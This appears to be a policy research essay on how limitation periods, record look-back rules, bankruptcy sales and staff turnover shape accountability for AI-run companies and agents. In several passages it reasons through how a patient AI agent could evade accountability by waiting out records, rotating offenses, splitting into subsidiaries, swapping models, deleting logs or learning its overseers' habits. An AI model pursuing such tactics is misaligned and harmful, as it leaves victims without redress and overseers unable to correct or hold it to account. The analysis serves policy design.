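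The score starts at five points. A company gets two more if it commits the new offense less than five years after a conviction for similar misconduct, and one more if the gap is between five and ten years. Two or more civil or administrative rulings on similar misconduct count the same as a conviction. At five points the fine is one to two times the base fine, and at seven it is 1.4 to 2.8 times. After ten years the old conviction adds nothing to the score, although the judge can still consider it when choosing a fine within the range.

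To see whether waiting would pay, suppose a company has just been convicted and has one chance to commit a similar crime worth $10 million, either now or in ten years. The base fine is also $10 million, no other adjustments apply, and the judge chooses the middle of the range. If caught, the company would pay a fine of $21 million if it committed the crime now, or $15 million if it waited ten years. Either way it would also lose the $10 million gain, because judges add to the fine any gain the company hasn't already given up.

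With a 20% chance of being caught, the crime is worth $3.8 million on average now and $5 million after the company's record expires. Waiting pays only if the company's discount rate is below 2.7% a year, which is lower than the rate Fish and colleagues measured for any AI model. With a 30% chance, the crime is worth $0.7 million now and $2.5 million later, so waiting pays at discount rates up to almost 13%, and all the models they tested would wait. If the chance is between 32% and 40%, the crime is profitable only after the record expires.

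In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors how to weigh a company's past cases when deciding whether to charge it and what settlement to offer. Criminal cases more than ten years old and civil or regulatory cases more than five years old still counted, but they "should generally be accorded less weight," according to the policy, as quoted in Jenner & Block's *Deputy Attorney General Announces Revisions to DOJ's Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies*. Mondaq's *DOJ Offers Additional Guidance on Corporate Criminal Enforcement* explains that each period runs from the earlier settlement to the new misconduct.

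In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division adopted a policy with a five-year look-back period for companies that report their own misconduct. A department-wide version replaced it in March 2026. Under the new version, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, any criminal case within the past five years counts against such a company, and a case about similar misconduct counts however old it is.

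The table shows what these rules would mean for an AI-run company convicted in January 2030 of overcharging customers, assuming prosecutors resolve each new case within a year.

| New offense | Sentencing guidelines, similar crime | 2022 policy | 2025 policy, similar crime | 2026 policy, similar crime | 2026 policy, different crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 2 extra points | Full weight | Counts | Counts | Counts |
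| 2036 | 1 extra point | Full weight | Doesn't count | Counts | Doesn't count |
| 2041 | No extra points | Less weight | Doesn't count | Counts | Doesn't count |

Under the 2026 policy, the simplest strategy, waiting and then committing the same crime again, no longer works. But even when a company's record counts against it, the outcome isn't always harsher. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), prosecutors may still drop the case after weighing the company's record against its cooperation. If they don't, the company can usually expect an agreement lasting less than three years and a fine at least 50% below the guideline range.

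An offender could also vary its crimes. Suppose a company rotates through four kinds of fraud, committing one every three years, and is convicted within a year each time. It repeats each kind only after twelve years, at least eleven years after its last conviction for that kind. Its history therefore never adds a point under the sentencing guidelines, provided that judges don't treat the four kinds as similar. The 2026 policy would cover this company, because its last conviction is always less than five years old. It would not cover a company that left six years between different crimes.

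A company can also keep its record short by using subsidiaries. If a part of a company has its own management and accounts, then under the guidelines only that part's history counts. This could matter a great deal, since an Australian study in Kluin and colleagues' review found that most offending took place in subsidiaries. An AI-run organization could set up a separate subsidiary for each risky activity at little cost. A judge would then have to decide whether ten subsidiaries run by the same model have separate managements.

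The 2022 policy gave the most weight to earlier misconduct under the same staff and managers, which raises a similar problem. If a new model counted as new management, an AI-run company could reduce the weight given to its record by updating its model.

All of these rules depend on the company having been caught the first time. The furniture maker would have no record in any of these systems, since no authority penalized it. The points for past offenses also don't apply to environmental crimes, so a polluter's history would affect its fine only through the judge's general discretion.

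### Leaving the record with the old company

A company doesn't need to wait out its record if it can leave that record behind by changing its legal form. The U.S. Sentencing Commission sensibly prevents this for criminal fines by having the record follow the business. A company that reorganizes as a new legal entity keeps its history, and when two companies merge and become separate divisions, each division keeps its own. But a buyer that acquires only the physical assets of a business starts with a clean record.

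The distinction is clear enough for a factory, but an AI-run company's business may consist mostly of an agent's instructions, memory and customer accounts. A new company that copies all of these onto different rented servers has bought no physical assets, yet it has taken over nearly everything that matters to the business. Under the rule's logic, the record should follow the agent's work, though a court would first have to find out that the copying had happened.

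Civil claims are easier to leave behind. A company can move a risky business into a separate firm, as DuPont did with Chemours, or sell its assets in bankruptcy. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that American courts can approve a sale "free and clear" of claims, so the buyer gets the assets and the claimants have to seek payment from what remains of the old company. With some exceptions, the bankrupt company can also transfer valuable contracts to the buyer, even if the contracts prohibit transfer, and reject burdensome ones. For an AI company, those contracts might include licenses for models and data.

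Such a sale can protect a buyer for a long time. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, a new company, New GM, bought most of the business free of claims against the old company. Texas sued New GM in 2024 for collecting and selling people's driving data. JD Supra's *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State Data Privacy Suit* describes how New GM used the order approving that sale to have parts of the suit removed. The order doesn't protect New GM from claims about its own conduct.

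A good argument for clean sales is that buyers pay more for a business without hidden liabilities, and the extra money goes to the old company's creditors, including people it has harmed. But someone whose illness hasn't appeared yet may not know to make a claim. If the furniture maker had gone bankrupt and sold its business in 2032, its creditors could have divided the money five years before the doctor spotted the lung disease. Courts do set some limits. In 2016, a federal appeals court let certain owners of old GM cars sue New GM over faulty ignition switches, because Old GM had known about the defect and hadn't properly notified them of the sale.

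Small companies often close and reopen under another name, leaving their debts and penalties with the old company. In the American trucking industry, a company's safety history is tied to its federal registration. An owner who faces fines or an order to stop operating can register a new company and keep using the same trucks and drivers. Regulators call these companies chameleon carriers.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked for "chameleons", trucking and bus companies that register under a new identity to escape their records, in a 2012 report that compared new registrations with older ones. It found that 1,136 new applicants showed signs of being chameleons in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. About 18% of the suspected chameleons had severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. These cases are only suspected, but the difference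 in crash rates suggests that the old records contained useful warnings.

Investigators could find these companies because their registration details matched those of earlier ones. An AI-run company may have no trucks, drivers or premises, so its human owner may be the only link to an earlier one. Researchers would have trouble finding such companies too. Kluin and colleagues note that samples shrink over time as companies close, merge or disappear from the lists researchers use. The studies therefore tend to lose track of companies that escape their past records by changing form.

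### What happened when Character.AI was sold?

Character.AI, which former Google engineers founded in 2021, runs an app on which people chat with AI characters. Several families sued the company and Google over harm to their children. The first to sue was the mother of a teenager who died by suicide, in the Florida case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her lawsuit and others in Colorado, New York and Texas. In October, Character.AI announced that it was bankrupt.

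In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would keep running and user data would move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of users under 18. TechSpot had reported in November that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats.

The announcement identifies who gets the data, but the court's order will determine which claims, if any, pass to the buyer. The auction took place under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which allows sales free of claims. If the order is typical, the buyer will get a working AI service and most of its users' data, while anyone with an unpaid claim against Character.AI will share the remaining money with its other creditors. Families who also have a claim against Google are in a better position, because Google can still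 pay.

Making the buyer responsible for all past harms would also have drawbacks. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST, opposes strict liability for AI (liability without proof of fault) because it could discourage the use of beneficial systems. Buyers who inherited unknown claims would likewise pay less for a failed AI company or refuse to buy it, leaving less money for the people it had already harmed.

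Keeping minors' data from the buyer protects their privacy but could make later harms harder to prove. If the old company deletes the chats when it closes, someone who used the app at 14 and sues at 19 may find that neither company has a record of what the AI told them.

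## Should claims against an AI agent expire?

A claim can expire even if every record of the harm still exists. Nearly all legal systems set limitation periods, which protect companies as well as people. For now, claims over an AI agent's actions are made against its owner or the company that deployed it. If courts could one day fine an agent or seize its funds, legislators would have to decide whether limitation periods should protect the agent too.

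Wistrich's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Statutes of Limitation* traces most American limitation periods to an English act of 1623. Under an older English rule, in force from 1275 to 1540, claims to land could go back to the coronation of Richard I in 1189 but no further. Waiting didn't protect a wrongdoer under that rule, because the heirs of someone who seized a field in 1300 could still face a claim in 1500. Modern periods usually start with the harm, so a wrongdoer can wait for them to end.

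### When the clock starts

In the furniture case, the workers' last exposure was at the end of 2030, and the law gave them six years to sue. Suppose one of them gets a diagnosis in June 2037. Her deadline depends on the country's rules:

| Rule | Clock starts | Claim expires |
|---|---|---|
| Six years from last exposure | End of 2030 | End of 2036 |
| The same, with a three-year pause for concealment | End of 2030 | End of 2039 |
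| Six years from discovery | June 2037 | June 2043 |
| Six years from discovery, but at most ten from last exposure | June 2037 | End of 2040 |

Pausing the clock is called tolling. The table assumes that the company falsely told its workers from the start of 2032 to the end of 2034 that the adhesive was harmless, and that a court doesn't count those three years.

A discovery rule starts the clock when the claimant discovers the harm or should have discovered it. If a doctor had told the worker in June 2034 that her cough might come from the glue, a court could start the clock then, and her claim would expire in June 2040.

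The ten-year limit in the last row is a statute of repose, which ends liability a fixed time after an act, regardless of what anyone discovers later. It shortens this worker's time to sue by two and a half years and prevents a colleague who gets the same diagnosis in 2041 from suing at all.

Some crimes can be prosecuted no matter how much time has passed. Kitai-Sangero (2013), in *Between Due Process and Forgiveness*, notes that Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia have no limitation periods for major offenses, and that most places with limitation periods exempt murder. The treaty behind the International Criminal Court rules them out for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. American federal prosecutors, by contrast, must start most cases within five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutes of Limitation in Federal Criminal Cases* (2012). The exceptions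 include crimes punishable by death and some terrorism and sex offenses. Overcharging customers or buying an unsafe glue would normally be subject to a time limit.

### Protections designed for people

A defendant can use an expired limitation period as a defense without claiming to be innocent. *Rethinking the Balance of Interests in Non-Exculpatory Defenses* groups limitation periods with executive immunity and the rule against trying someone twice, because each can prevent deserved punishment to protect another interest. An AI agent therefore has a good claim to the defense only if it, or someone behind it, has an interest worth protecting.

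The most familiar such interest is a fair trial. Witnesses forget, papers go missing, and an innocent defendant may no longer find anyone to confirm an alibi. Kitai-Sangero doubts that protecting fair trials is the main purpose of limitation periods. Legislators usually set longer periods for serious crimes, although there is no reason to think that witnesses remember those crimes for longer. Many American prosecutors can also charge an unknown suspect identified only by a DNA profile, which gives them more time without warning the suspect to save evidence. Kitai-Sangero sees some sense in replacing the fixed deadline with a presumption that the delay has hurt the defense.

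Prosecutors could often rebut that presumption if the defendant were an AI agent. A log the agent wrote in 2028 is just as clear in 2045, unless someone has deleted or altered it. An agent or operator that controls the logs can delete them and benefit from the missing evidence. But a new owner who bought the furniture company in 2034 would have a better case for protection, because the company had already deleted the logs that might show a manager overruling the agent.

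Wistrich gives more weight to repose, which includes peace of mind, settled expectations, and lower spending on insurance and evidence storage. Kitai-Sangero quotes the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who asked in 1897, "why is peace more desirable after twenty years than before?" One answer is that people make plans they can't easily undo, such as retiring, giving money to their children or selling a business.

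The case for letting claims expire remains fairly strong for the owners and deployers of an AI agent, even if it doesn't apply to the agent. Owners may retire and may worry about old lawsuits, while an agent doesn't retire and nobody has shown that it worries. An insurer would also find it hard to price a policy that covers an agent's decisions forever, and the company that deployed the agent would have to pay for that uncertainty.

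People also change. Kitai-Sangero discusses Derek Parfit's example of a 90-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at 20. Punishing him now seems pointless or even unjust. But many limitation periods last only two or three years, too short for most people to change much, and they also protect offenders who feel no remorse. Someone who stops offending may just have lost the opportunity, like the Nazi murderers who returned to law-abiding lives after the war.

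An operator can change an AI agent more thoroughly than time changes a person, by replacing its model. The operator can then test the new model on the 2028 adhesive order, whereas nobody can put the 90-year-old back in the brawl to see what has changed. If the new model buys the fans, there is little reason to shut it down for what the old one did, but the company still has the savings and the workers are still ill.

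Kitai-Sangero also considers an argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that offenders usually lose the benefit of an old crime. They spend the money or the goods wear out, so 30 years after a small theft the thief probably has nothing left from it. A persistent agent could be an exception. If it had invested the furniture maker's $900,000 at 5% a year from the end of 2030, it would have had about $1.7 million by the end of 2043.

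Deadlines also protect defendants from being judged by newer standards, which Wistrich considers a strong reason for them. By 2043, a judge may think it obvious that a purchasing agent should follow ventilation advice, even if few companies checked whether their agents did in 2028. The owner can fairly ask to be judged by the standards of 2028. A court could do that without barring the claim, if someone had kept a record of those standards.

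Wistrich thinks reducing the number of lawsuits is a weak reason for time limits on claims. It could become stronger if AI agents handle millions of transactions and other agents search the old ones for grounds to sue. Encouraging claimants to act promptly is a better reason, but the usual deadline is bad at this. With a four-year period, a claim keeps its full value until the last day and is worthless the day after. People also tend to underestimate how long a task will take. In one experiment Wistrich describes, people who expected a tax refund planned to file about 28 days before the deadline but filed about 15 days before it.

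Wistrich would reduce a claim's value gradually the longer the claimant delays. If a claim lost 10% of its original value for each year after discovery, the worker who got her diagnosis in June 2037 and sued in June 2040 would recover 70% of her loss. Her own delay would reduce her recovery, but the years before the disease appeared would not, and a patient defendant would have no single date to wait for. The method is harder to apply to remedies other than money, such as a shutdown, which a court can't reduce by a percentage.

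### Why Listokin's argument depends on impatience

In *Efficient Time Bars*, Listokin (2002) defends criminal limitation periods on economic grounds. Potential criminals tend to discount the future more than society does, so a punishment long after the crime does little to deter them but may still cost society a lot. After a long enough delay, the deterrence is no longer worth the cost, and it is more efficient to let the case expire.

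Listokin adds a delay between crime and punishment to the standard economic model of law enforcement and derives the best limitation period for a crime. In simulations, some American limitation periods were broadly consistent with the best ones, but Listokin thinks this was probably a coincidence.

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why the discount rates matter so much. Suppose a punishment is as bad for the offender as losing $100,000, and it costs society $50,000 to investigate the crime and carry out the punishment. Society discounts at 3% a year. If the punishment follows immediately, each dollar that society spends buys $2 of deterrence. With a delay, it buys the following amounts, with costs and deterrence both valued at the time of the crime:

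| Offender's discount rate | Deterrence per dollar after 10 years | After 20 years | Delay at which it falls to $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.37 | $0.07 | 4 years |
| 10% | $0.99 | $0.49 | 10 years |
| 4.9% | $1.65 | $1.37 | 36 years |
| 3% | $2.00 | $2.00 | Never |

If society values a dollar of deterrence at a dollar, the last column gives the best limitation period. It is four years for a very impatient offender, but 36 years for one with the 4.9% discount rate that Fish and colleagues measured for GPT-5. If the offender is as patient as society, Listokin's argument gives no reason for the case ever to expire. If the offender is even more patient, late punishment would deter more per dollar than early punishment.

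Some evidence suggests that human offenders are impatient. IZA's *Is becoming criminal a matter of time* describes a Swedish study that began in 1966, when researchers asked 13-year-olds in the Stockholm area whether they would prefer 900 kronor now or 9,000 kronor in five years. Those who cared less about the future were more likely to commit crimes, especially property crimes. Preferring the 900 kronor implies a discount rate above 46% a year, about four times the highest rate that Fish and colleagues found in an AI model.

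Listokin's argument still holds for an impatient owner. If the owner of the furniture company discounts at 10%, a penalty in 2043 has little influence on the instructions they give the agent in 2028. The owner can also make the agent impatient, since models mostly follow a discount rate given in the prompt. Extending the deadline would then raise the cost of enforcement without deterring much.

A legislature could let claims on the agent's funds last longer, while claims against the owner personally expire as they do now. But the funds usually belong to the owner, so the owner would still lose money over an old matter. Limiting late claims to the gain that the agent still holds would at least protect the owner's other savings. Listokin's argument is also weaker for fines than for prison, because collecting money from an account is cheap once a court has established the facts.

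### More care or more mistaken claims?

Accident law involves a different trade-off, in which a longer limitation period gives people more reason to be careful but also leads to more lawsuits, including mistaken ones. In *Statutes of limitations for accident cases*, Baker and Miceli (2000) tested a model of the best period by comparing 47 American states' 1916 periods for personal injury and property damage with 1910 census data. They used the earliest adequate data to reduce the influence of historical habit on the results. The model explained the differences between states reasonably well. That fits the idea that legislatures were balancing costs and benefits, but it doesn't show that longer periods made anyone more careful.

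The trade-off also doesn't explain why old claims should be less worthwhile than new ones. Lando (2007), in *A Rationale for the Limitation Period in Sales Law*, reviews the possible reasons. Miceli's own answer is that people discount future lawsuits when they decide how careful to be, but this is as doubtful for a patient agent as Listokin's argument. Landes and Posner point instead to deteriorating evidence, which makes trials more expensive and mistakes more likely, however patient the defendant is.

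Lando adds another reason for letting claims expire. As a product ages, it becomes more likely to break through ordinary wear, so more complaints have nothing to do with a defect. Slow diseases raise a similar problem. By 2050, some of the furniture workers would have had trouble breathing anyway, because of smoking or age, and a court would struggle to tell which illnesses the adhesive had caused. Mistaken claims could therefore become more common even if the agent's logs were complete.

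A 2002 change in Danish law provides a rough natural experiment. It extended the period for complaints about faulty goods from one year to two. Lando sent questionnaires to 1,300 retailers the following year and received 291 useful responses. Of those who answered the question about product range, about 14% had clearly changed theirs because of complaints, and another 29% had done so in a few cases. In consumer electronics, justified claims for repair or replacement rose by 20% to 30%.

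About 36% of retailers also reported more unjustified claims, while 30% reported more claims overall. But some of these effects may have come from another change in the law, which required sellers to prove that they had not caused any fault that appeared within six months. The longer deadline also added only one year for goods such as shoes and televisions, whereas a lung disease can take decades to appear. Still, some Danish sellers responded to it by dropping goods that led to complaints.

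Courts often have less evidence than this. Indiana's special limitation period for medical malpractice starts with the treatment, even if the patient discovers the harm later. Four cases challenged this rule in the state's supreme court more than 20 years after its adoption, but the judges received little empirical evidence on it, according to Bovbjerg and Schumm in *Judicial Policy and Quantitative Research*.

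### Running down the clock in Italy

American federal prosecutors only have to start a case before the deadline. In Italy, the time limit used to keep running through the trial and every appeal, so defendants could escape by prolonging the case. For a first-time offender who had bribed a foreign official, the final limit was seven and a half years.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, oversees a treaty against foreign bribery. Its *In support of its active enforcement efforts, Italy should urgently extend timeframe* (2012) reports that Italy had concluded prosecutions against 60 defendants for such bribery over a decade, but had penalized only 3 companies and 9 individuals. The OECD identified the limitation period as the main reason for the poor results.

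The OECD (2011) reports in its evaluation of Italy that 12 defendants avoided punishment for lack of evidence or on other grounds. Of the remaining 48, 30 avoided punishment because time ran out, including three whom a court had penalized before their cases expired on appeal. In one case over the United Nations oil-for-food program, a judge ordered the seizure of €63.1 million for the value of the contracts and nearly €900,000 for the bribes. A court in Milan reduced the seizure to €1.3 million, and an appeals court then canceled it because all the offenses had expired.

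Some of the delay was deliberate. Prosecutors and defense lawyers told the OECD that individuals tried to prolong their cases until they expired and routinely appealed to the highest court. Settling could cut a defendant's penalty by a third, but defendants had little reason to settle when waiting could remove the penalty altogether. Companies were keener to settle quickly because they wanted to protect their image and avoid a ban on public contracts.

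Even so, 15 of the 20 companies escaped because their cases expired, and slow authorities seem to have been the main cause. A company's limitation period was only five years from the offense. Prosecutors could stop it from expiring by notifying the company of the charge, but they often needed evidence against individuals first and sent the notice too late. They also complained of a serious lack of resources. If they sent the notice in time, the company had no final deadline to wait for, which may be another reason companies preferred to settle. The Italian figures are therefore good evidence that people delay cases until they expire, but not that companies do.

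An AI-run company might behave more like the individuals. If it has no public contracts and little reputation to lose, it has less reason to settle. Being a defendant would also be less unpleasant for it. Gatta's *Fighting Corruption in Italy* describes the Tangentopoli corruption trials of the 1990s, most of which ended without a conviction, mainly because the limitation period ran out. For many defendants, the real punishment was pretrial detention, the investigation and the publicity, most of which an AI agent could also avoid.

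Italy has since given prosecutors more time to pursue individuals. In March 2017, the Senate passed a bill to extend the limitation period, and the OECD (2017) urged the lower house to adopt it. Under legislation from 2019 and 2021, the period stops running at the first judgment, although the 2021 law also allows a case to end if an appeal takes too long. According to the National Law Review, the limit is 15 years for individuals and 5 for companies. The publication mentions a bribery case in which individuals faced prosecution although the charges against their company had expired.

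The OECD's *Despite notable achievements, concerning issues impede Italy's further progress* (2022) criticized Italy for giving companies a shorter limitation period than people. In a 2024 follow-up, the OECD said that the period for companies "remains far too short" and that enforcement might be declining. A shorter period for companies makes little sense if the aim is to stop defendants from outlasting accountability, because a company can wait longer than a person.

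### Bringing expired claims back

Legislatures sometimes revive expired claims. More than seventeen American states have opened temporary windows for lawsuits over past child sexual abuse, according to First Things' *Window of Opportunism*, an opinion article that opposes them. Northeastern Global News' *New York waived the statute of limitations for civil sex abuse suits* describes a one-year window for people abused as adults. The law professor Daniel Medwed supports such waivers because trauma often delays reporting. RAINN (2025), a group that campaigns against sexual violence, says a longer filing period doesn't make a claim easier to win, since the claimant must still prove it under the same rules of evidence.

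*Window of Opportunism* objects that these laws mainly target institutions with money. It also disputes how long victims take to come forward, citing a 1994 study in which people first disclosed incest at an average age of 26. But telling a relative is much easier than suing. Legal Reader reports that county officials are pushing to change the laws because they fear having to pay billions of dollars. Much of that money would come from current taxpayers, who had no part in the abuse.

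The objection about who pays would be weaker for a persistent agent that still holds the gain from the harm, and stronger for an owner who bought the agent later without knowing about the harm. Medical records could show when a slow disease appeared, so a court wouldn't need to decide how trauma had affected when the claimant sued.

Criminal cases carry the additional risk of punishing an innocent person. The American Civil Liberties Union gave this reason for opposing a 2016 California bill on time limits for sex crimes, according to PBS's *Why do state laws put an expiration date on sex crimes*. American legislatures can extend a time limit that is still running, but they can't revive an expired prosecution because the Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal laws. Dorf on Law's *The Epstein Indictment and Statutes of Limitations* (2019) explains how this rule affected the case against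 the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Congress removed the time limit for child sex trafficking in 2006, while the old five-year period for conduct in 2002 was still running, so prosecutors could include that conduct in his 2019 indictment.

The possibility of revival could deter a patient agent even if no legislature ever revived a claim. In the earlier example with a six-year deadline, the agent expected to lose 0.8B in penalties for a gain of B, so causing the harm was profitable. Suppose the agent also believes that if it escapes for six years, a later law has a 10% chance of reviving the claim and making it pay. Its expected loss then rises to B, so it only breaks even. An owner with a high discount rate would give little weight to the same risk.

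Legislatures are more likely to revive claims for victims who attract public sympathy. They might act for workers with scarred lungs, but probably not for customers who each overpaid by $4. A patient agent that understood this would have more reason to avoid causing illness than to avoid overcharging.

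## What do overseers forget, and do their standards loosen?

A legal claim can stay open for decades without anyone knowing enough to bring it. Institutional memory is what an organization still knows and can use after the people who learned it have left. In the furniture case, both managers who had reviewed the agent's orders were gone by 2034, three years before a doctor spotted the lung disease.

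Suppose the manager who left in 2031 had noticed that the gluing hall smelled stronger after the change of adhesive, but never mentioned it because she had no evidence of a problem. She also knew that the company had started requiring buyers to read data sheets after a worker collapsed in 2019, and that maintenance kept a few old air readings in a cabinet. Her successor knows the rule but not the reason for it, assumes it is a formality, and doesn't think to ask maintenance for air readings.

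People can stop passing on what they know even if they stay at the company. *Why Are the New People Making the Same Mistakes* (2018), a conference paper on safety in chemical plants, lists promotions, new duties and even vacations among the times when critical safety information goes missing.

It helps for a while if several people know. If three people remember the smell and each has a 25% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that at least one is still there is 56% after five years and 21% after nine, when the doctor spots the disease. In the earlier model, understanding fades more slowly, at 10% a year, so 41% of it remains after nine years. Colleagues also tend to leave together, for example when an office moves or closes, so extra witnesses may help less than these figures indicate.

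### Accidents that happen twice

In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993), Trevor Kletz, a former safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, argues that organizations have no memory and that their accidents therefore recur. He describes four serious accidents in the British chemical industry that happened again in the same company ten or more years later, though not always in the same part of it. In his view, the companies already had the knowledge to prevent the second accident but failed to use it. *Remembering Trevor Kletz* (Human Factors 101, 2020), written by a former regulator, notes that Kletz's books contain many more such cases.

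Kletz picked accidents that recurred, so his cases can't show how often companies learn from accidents. A company with dozens of plants would also have some similar accidents by chance, even if its staff remembered every earlier one.

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* After a serious drug error, a company ran more extensive clinical trials and published more about the results. Its focus on safety then weakened as the press lost interest and new products seemed more urgent.

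Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* lists staff turnover, complacency, reorganization and changes of leadership among the possible reasons, but doesn't specify how much each contributes. Some managers may have remembered the error and decided that new drugs now mattered more, in which case better record-keeping would not have changed their decision.

### Do banks forget their bad loans?

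*The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior* (Berger and Udell, 2002) tested whether banks lend more freely the longer it has been since their last wave of bad loans. Berger and Udell expected this because new loan officers have never seen loans go bad in large numbers, and experienced ones get out of practice at spotting trouble.

Berger and Udell used more than 200,000 observations of American banks' loan growth from 1980 to 2000. They dated each bank's last crisis to the year in the past decade when its reserve for loan losses was highest relative to its loans. For every additional year since then, the bank's commercial lending grew about 0.53 percentage points faster. After five years that adds 2.65 points, a large difference when average growth was 6.5%. The pattern held for banks of every size, and it remained after they controlled for whatever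 affected all banks in the same year.

An increase in lending doesn't necessarily mean that standards loosened. Looser standards might also have led banks to charge risky borrowers too little. The extra interest on commercial loans fell by up to 0.05 percentage points a year at banks with less than $1 billion in assets, but hardly changed at larger banks. Senior managers, mostly at large banks, did not report easing their standards as the last crisis receded. Berger and Udell suggest that the managers may not have intended the loosening, or may have been trying to counteract it.

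Berger and Udell measured time since the last crisis, but not how many loan officers had left or what those who stayed remembered. Banks might also lend more simply because they have recovered, although the study adjusted for several measures of their financial health.

Their explanation for why internal checks fail applies to slow harms. Banks judge loan officers mainly by the loans that go wrong, so after several good years a reviewer has little evidence to tell careful officers from lucky ones. A manager reviewing the furniture maker's agent had the same problem from 2028 to 2037, because no order had visibly gone wrong.

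### When the supervisors quit

In September 1983, an American regulator of savings and loan associations, banks that mainly made home loans, moved its regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Most of the other eleven were clerical staff, and only two supervisors remained for nearly 500 institutions in five states.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) used the move as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*. The move was unrelated to the banks' condition, and federally chartered institutions in other regions followed the same rules, so they could serve as a comparison group. After the move, institutions in the affected region raised the share of their assets in risky real estate investments by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than the comparison group did. Their capital averaged only about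 3.5% of assets, so modest losses could ruin them.

The gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. In early 1986, other regional offices agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week inspection campaign, and the extra risk-taking stopped. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different regulator, did not show this pattern. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, also report that failures became more expensive, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent institutions.

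This is strong evidence that losing supervisors can change behavior even if the written rules stay the same. It is weaker evidence about memory, because two people could not have supervised 500 institutions however much they remembered. Before the move, the regional office's president had warned that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market," so some of the damage probably came from lost experience, but the study can't separate the effect of lost experience from that of having too few staff.

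*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* comes closer to measuring the loss of unwritten knowledge. After a bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks nearby. The paper's explanation is that local supervisors pick up information that the reported figures don't fully capture. A manager who reviews orders from another city lacks this kind of information, such as the smell of adhesive in the gluing hall.

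Elections can also cause heavy staff turnover. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared Brazilian towns where a new party narrowly won with towns where it narrowly lost. Where the new party won, it replaced many municipal employees, including some below management level. Test scores in schools the towns controlled fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, a small effect, while scores in schools under other authorities did not change. This suggests that replacing many public employees at once makes services worse even when the new employees hold the same posts, though teaching isn't oversight.

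### New inspectors find more

Turnover can also improve oversight. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied 426,831 restaurant inspections in Florida. Inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported 27% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. Some of this gap arose because inspectors care about different things, and restaurants learn what their usual inspector looks for. After adjusting for those differences, they still found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They think inspectors pay most attention the first time.

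A persistent agent could learn its overseers' habits thoroughly. After fifty reviews, it might have noted that one manager checks every price but never opens a data sheet. When that manager leaves, the agent has to deal with somebody whose habits it doesn't know, which is one argument for rotating auditors.

The restaurant and bank results are compatible because a dirty kitchen is visible on the day of the visit. A new manager at the furniture factory might notice the missing fans sooner than someone who had walked past the same wall for six years, but could not see that the agent had changed the adhesive in 2028 with the data sheet on file. Turnover therefore helps most while a harm is still going on, because a new overseer is least likely to catch the agent after the harm has stopped.

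### Who has left the AI safety teams?

The people who oversee AI agents have been changing jobs quickly. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026. In July, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after two years in the post. The company named an interim successor and put its safety and research teams under one leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Wired. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research lead.

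Some of this knowledge went to competitors. Chang (2026) noted in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic. A researcher who changes employers still knows which old test results looked suspicious, but usually can't look them up or tell the new employer about them.

Turnover has been even faster at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the American government's AI testing body. The institute is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, which reportedly faced planned layoffs in early 2025 (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). Slides from June 2025 listed acting officials in at least six NIST posts, including chief counsel and chief financial officer, and announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation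 (CAISI) (NIST, 2025).

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) reports that his departure left federal AI oversight without a permanent head. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head in July. He had been sworn in at NIST only on June 30, according to the standards organization ANSI (2026).

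Staff turnover matters more if findings stay inside the institute. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results for advanced AI models. The letter (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) doesn't confirm the order. If it is real, outside researchers can't preserve what a departing tester knew about a model, because they never saw the results.

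Nobody has published evidence of how these departures affected oversight. The press covers leaders, but the people who remember an odd test result usually work several levels below them. The institute may also have kept its priorities through the changes. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, an undated page that uses a different name for the institute, says that seventeen tasks from an earlier government plan still apply.

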